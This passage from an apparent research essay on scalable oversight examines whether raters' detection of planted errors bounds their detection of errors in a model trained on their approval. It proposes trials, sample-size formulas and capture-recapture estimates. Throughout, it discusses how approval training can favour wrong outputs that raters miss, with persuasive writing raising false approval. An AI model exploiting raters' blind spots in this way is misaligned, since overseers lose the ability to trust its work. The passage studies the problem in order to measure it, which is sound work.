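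Planting an error can also leave marks, such as a line in a slightly different style. If raters notice them, the detection rate for planted errors will overstate how well people find ordinary bugs. McAleese and colleagues looked for such marks by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled and larger ones did steadily better, so the marks were not glaring.

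### Effort, strictness and the form of the verdict

Journal reviewers write a report and may stop once they have found a fatal flaw, whereas raters of AI output usually give a single verdict. A gap between their detection rates could come entirely from that difference. This is fairly easy to fix. The experimenter puts one error in each output and gives every rater the same form, time limit and pay for both kinds of error. (Errors are also rarer in ordinary work than in most trials, a further reason for reviewers to miss them.)

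Raters' strictness is harder to deal with. Fluent output may make raters more willing to approve everything, right or wrong. Their detection rate would then fall even if they could still tell good work from bad as well as before. That fall matters to anyone relying on their approval, but it has a different remedy from a loss of that ability, since a developer could tell the raters to be stricter.

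An experimenter can separate raters' ability to spot errors from their readiness to report them by mixing in correct outputs and asking for a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. The experimenter can then measure how often a wrong output gets a lower confidence rating than a correct one, which doesn't depend on how much doubt each rater needs before calling an output wrong. In *EduPanel*, this happened 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experts in that study often doubted the planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings of the videos. Counting doubts would therefore give a much higher detection rate than counting changed decisions.

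### Do the raters' misses reach the reward?

There are good reasons to doubt the third condition, that misses persist and the reward model learns them. In Zhang's experiments, programs that the weak test suite wrongly accepted didn't become a larger share of the rewarded programs. A reward model can also have faults that no rater shares. Researchers can check both parts before they train anything.

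Checking persistence requires two raters for each wrong output. If each rater catches a third of the errors and all misses are due to chance, both will catch the same error 11 percent of the time (a third of a third). In the example with three kinds of error, both will catch it 15 percent of the time. The extra four percentage points are V, the variance in the survivor formula, so the overlap beyond chance measures how much room there is for selection to lower the detection rate.

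Researchers can check the reward by comparing its scores with the raters' detection rates on wrong outputs only. The reweighting formula predicts a fall in the detection rate only if the wrong outputs that raters tend to miss score higher than the ones they tend to catch. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their two-test reward and human verdicts, but this correlation can't show whether that is true, because it covers right and wrong programs together. A reward could correlate well with human verdicts just by scoring correct programs above wrong ones.

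### Raters who learn

The formulas also assume that raters' accuracy stays constant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Individual raters working unaided were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round and 82.7 percent in a later round, after the same pool had had more practice.

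Those accuracies cover true and false sentences together, so they aren't detection rates, and the people who came back may have been the better raters. But if practice does help this much, a planted-error rate from the first round would be out of date by the later one. Raters could then catch a larger share of a trained model's errors than the old rate, even if the argument from selection is sound.

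However, practice may not help raters catch the errors that remain after training. Raters learn fastest about mistakes that somebody points out to them, and a developer who retrains on their new verdicts will remove those mistakes from the output, leaving the ones raters haven't learned to see. I know of no evidence on whether raters learn to catch errors faster than retraining removes them. A trial could test this by giving half the raters feedback on what they missed, then measuring everyone's detection rates for planted and trained errors again some weeks later.

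Experience doesn't always make people more sceptical, either. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

### Tools, critics and extra raters

Even if all four conditions hold, a rate measured on unaided people poorly predicts how well people can do with help. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, AI critics caught far more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, and contractors who started from a critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone.

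However, in the experiment in the paper's appendix, the critics did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program from pairs of competitive programming solutions. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they had sampled the model many times to find pairs that people struggled with but sampled only one criticism of each solution. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether contractors could run the code. Even so, a critic that helps people find planted bugs may not help them as much with errors that come out of heavy selection.

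The form of AI assistance also affects raters' accuracy. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds on the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident. Showing raters the search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In the later round with practised raters, showing the evidence made no measurable difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy.

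Adding more raters can also help. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy in the first round from 75.1 to 80.6 percent. But a majority vote improves on a single rater only where most raters are right, and it does worse where most are wrong. In the example with three kinds of error, a majority of five raters catches 68 percent of the easy errors, 16 percent of the middling ones and under 1 percent of the hard ones. Its average is 28 percent, compared with 33 percent for a single rater. On the errors left after training, the majority catches 9 percent and a single rater catches 18 percent.

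Testing the bound for assisted review would mean giving half the raters the tool, both for planted errors and for the trained model's errors. The bound fails if raters with the tool catch a larger share of the trained model's errors than raters without it catch of the planted ones, which seems quite likely if the tool is good. A more cautious claim is that raters with the tool catch no larger a share of the trained model's errors than of the planted ones, and this could well hold. It would need retesting if the developer then trained on the assisted raters' verdicts, because training would start to favour errors that get past the rater and the tool together.

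### A trial with three sets of errors

Wen and colleagues had people judge errors a model made before and after training, but not planted errors. The decisive trial would add planted errors and have the same raters judge all three sets. Programming tasks would suit this trial because tests can establish which programs are wrong.

1. Raters judge a large number of programs by the starting model, and researchers train a reward model on their verdicts.
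2. The researchers train the language model against that reward and save copies at several stages. They train a second copy for the same number of steps with true correctness as the reward, like the control that Wen and colleagues used.
3. Programmers who haven't seen the raters' verdicts insert one error into each of a set of correct programs by the starting model.
4. A large test suite supplies the gold labels, and experts settle the doubtful cases, since strict suites have bugs of their own.
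5. Other experts, who don't know where each program came from, grade the severity of its error. The researchers then pick sets with the same mix of grades.
6. The raters judge the programs in random order, with correct programs mixed in. Every task appears in every arm, but no rater sees the same task twice.

The reward model and the language model must both receive everything the raters see. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (ICLR Blogposts) attributed the falling accuracy in the reading experiment largely to missing text, so a new trial with the same text missing would not resolve the question.

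Using the same tasks in every arm limits which tasks the trial can include. The starting model must sometimes solve each task, to provide a correct program in which to plant errors, and sometimes fail it. The approval-trained model must also still fail it sometimes. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about tasks far beyond the model's ability, where training on approval may do the most harm.

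The test needs the control because errors can become harder to catch even when training doesn't reward approval. Kirchner and Chen found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions less legible. The effect of rewarding approval is therefore the fall in the detection rate after approval training minus any fall in the control.

The trial could also distinguish hidden errors from disguised ones by adding a set of correct programs written by the approval-trained model. The programmers would insert the same planted errors into these programs. If raters miss the errors more often in these programs than in the starting model's, training has changed the surrounding code (by making it more tangled, for example) and not only the mix of errors.

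### How many judgments it takes

Let p and q be the detection rates in two arms. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a true difference between them, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, a trial needs approximately

**judgments per arm = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²**

Detecting a fall from 33 to 23 percent would take about 310 judgments of wrong outputs per arm. A fall to 18 percent would take about 130, and a fall to 27 percent, the effect of a single review in the worked example, would take about 910.

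The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, and applying it when they aren't can make a chance difference look significant. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on planted defects in eight cases, with three runs per case. One version of the reviewer found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a significant difference if all the runs are independent (p = 0.017). But repeat runs of a case tended to agree. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and reviewer, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. When Kwon treated the case as the unit, p rose to 0.0625, and none of the study's comparisons was significant. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases, and that more runs of the same eight would not have helped.

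The same problem arises with human raters. If k raters judge each output, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same wrong output. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ equals V / (m(1 − m)), with m and V as in the survivor formula. The persistent misses that allow selection to have an effect therefore also make a second rater's verdict less informative. In the three-kinds example, ρ is 0.19, and with five raters per output the trial would need about 550 judgments per arm, spread over 110 outputs.

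Using the same raters in every arm is less of a problem, because a rater's leniency affects every arm and mostly cancels out in the comparison. Jain and colleagues accounted for repeated sentences with mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much sentences differ along with the effect under study. The same method can account for repeated raters and tasks together.

Training runs need repeating as well. In Kwon's study, two sets of 24 runs had identical first-round instructions, yet one set found 15 defects in that round and the other found 20. Two training runs with the same settings can also produce models that behave differently. A trial with thousands of judgments but only one trained model would mostly measure that model, which is a reason to use several random seeds, as Zhang did with five for each test suite.

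The trial would be expensive but feasible. It would take 550 judgments each for the planted errors, the starting model, the approval-trained model and the control, or 2,200 in total, and an equal number of correct programs would double that. At ten minutes a program, the limit Wen and colleagues set, this comes to about 730 hours, almost five times the length of their human study. That excludes the intermediate stages and the verdicts needed to train the reward model. Computing would also be a real cost for a university group. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll needed eight A100 processors, a type of chip used to train AI models, for about three days per run on the full stories.

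### Results that would support or refute the bounds

The same-rater bound can turn out true for the wrong reason, and it can also fail when selection is plainly at work. These invented results show the main possibilities:

| Planted errors caught | Starting model's errors caught | Caught after approval training | Caught after correctness training | Same-rater bound | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
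| 33% | 33% | 23% | 32% | Supported | Training on approval hid the errors |
| 33% | 33% | 23% | 24% | Supported | Training of either kind hid the errors |
| 45% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Supported | The planted errors were easy, with no sign of selection |
| 25% | 40% | 30% | 39% | Refuted | Training hid the errors, but the planted ones were hidden better |

Measurements at intermediate stages help show whether selection caused the drop in detection. If it did, the detection rate should keep falling as the model earns more reward, at least until the errors that are easy to catch are gone. A sudden drop at the first saved copy, with no change afterwards, would suggest a simpler cause, such as a new format that raters find hard to read.

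A trial that finds no fall could still have missed a small one. With 310 independent judgments per arm and rates near 33 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way. A measured difference of zero would rule out a ten-point fall but not a five-point one. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a fall they would count as none, as Zhang did by registering a margin of 1.5 points for the harm to the model's ability.

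The trial does not test the undetected-error floor, because it deliberately uses tasks that every model sometimes gets wrong. To test the floor, raters have to judge a random sample of all the trained model's outputs, and every output in the sample needs a gold label. The claim fails if the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved is smaller than the current error rate times the planted miss rate. The same sample would show whether that share had risen or fallen since training began, which matters more to users than any detection rate.

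### Picking the best-rated stored output

A developer with a store of rated outputs can test the effect of selection without training anything. For each task, the developer takes n stored outputs known to be wrong and gives the highest-rated one to new raters from the same pool, along with a wrong output picked at random. If new raters tend to miss the same errors as the earlier raters, they should catch the random errors more often. Zhang cites related work by Zhou (2026), in which training against an AI judge inflated scores, and so did picking the best-scoring of N outputs without any training.

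The test requires new raters because the outputs were selected using the original raters' verdicts. Those verdicts would show a fall in detection even if every miss had been due to chance.

This test selects more strongly when each output has more verdicts. With one yes-or-no verdict per output, the best of n is just an output that one person approved. A larger n then adds almost nothing, and the detection rate in the three-kinds example stops falling at 27 percent. With five verdicts per output and a large enough n, the selected output will usually have unanimous approval, and the rate falls to about 15 percent. A reward model's scores could select even more strongly, but they would also introduce the model's own faults.

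I think this is the best of the cheaper designs because it tests the fourth step of the argument directly and needs only gold labels and a few hundred new judgments. It can't find errors that the starting model writes less than about once in n attempts, or show what happens over many rounds of training. If the detection rate doesn't fall even with strong selection, there is much less reason to expect it to fall after training.

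### Raters who did not supply the training signal

Another test that takes little work uses an existing model and raters who had no part in training it. If these raters also catch fewer errors in the model's output after training than before, the errors depend on weaknesses that many people share. If only the original raters catch fewer, a developer could restore much of the lost detection by changing reviewers.

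The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues was partly a test of this kind. Its task-specific reward was based on verdicts from another research group's participants, who had no time limit, while newly hired people checked the final answers. False approval still rose. But that reward model couldn't see the stories, so the increase may reflect persuasive writing in general more than the habits of particular raters. In the programming experiment, by contrast, the reward was modelled on its own evaluators' tests. Nobody has compared original raters and outsiders on the same outputs.

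A planted-error rate for one group does not bound the rate for the other. In the railway data, the faults that code readers missed were, if anything, slightly easier than average for testers to find.

### Non-experts with an expert on hand

All these tests need gold labels, which are hard to get when the raters can't judge the work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes one solution, the "sandwiching" experiment, which it credits to Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). A non-expert supervises a capable model with the help of some technique, and an expert who could judge the work reliably stays out until the end. The gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision shows how well the technique works.

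Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain could come from people answering when they know the answer and trusting the model when they don't. This takes no skill at spotting the model's errors, and it helps less as models come to know everything their users know.

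Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people for questions that were hard without special knowledge, on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Someone who accepted every answer would score 75 percent and have a detection rate of zero. A sandwiching trial that reports only overall accuracy can therefore hide a complete failure to detect errors. Reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

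Sandwiching provides gold labels for testing the same-rater bound, but doesn't test it on its own. It becomes a test if the model has been trained on the non-experts' approval and the trial reports their detection rate on wrong answers before and after that training. Even then, the experts' misses limit the test, because an error that both groups miss is counted as correct work.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither can see

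The design that takes the least work is the version of Mills's method that uses one reviewer's finds in place of planted errors, and it needs no gold labels. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, a second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there would be 60 in total. Together the two reviewers found 50, so ten would remain.

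*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs only three totals: the defects found by the first alone, by the second alone, and by both. A company could add these up over thousands of outputs, which makes the method attractive for routine monitoring.

The weak point is the assumption that a second reviewer who finds half of the errors the first reviewer found has also found half of all errors. Errors that one reviewer has caught tend to be easier than average for the other, which makes the estimated total too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes the same problem in public health and demography, where people on one list are often more likely to be on the other. In the three-kinds example, the estimate would average 72 percent of the true total before training on approval and 64 percent after, so it becomes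 less reliable once selection has taken effect.

No amount of data fixes this if there are errors that reviewers never notice. If the output had 100 more errors that neither reviewer would ever notice, the lists would still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 160. More reviewers help to some extent, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspections. With four lists, an analyst can see that some errors are harder to find than others. But errors that appear on none of the lists don't affect the counts, so training could double their number without changing the estimate.
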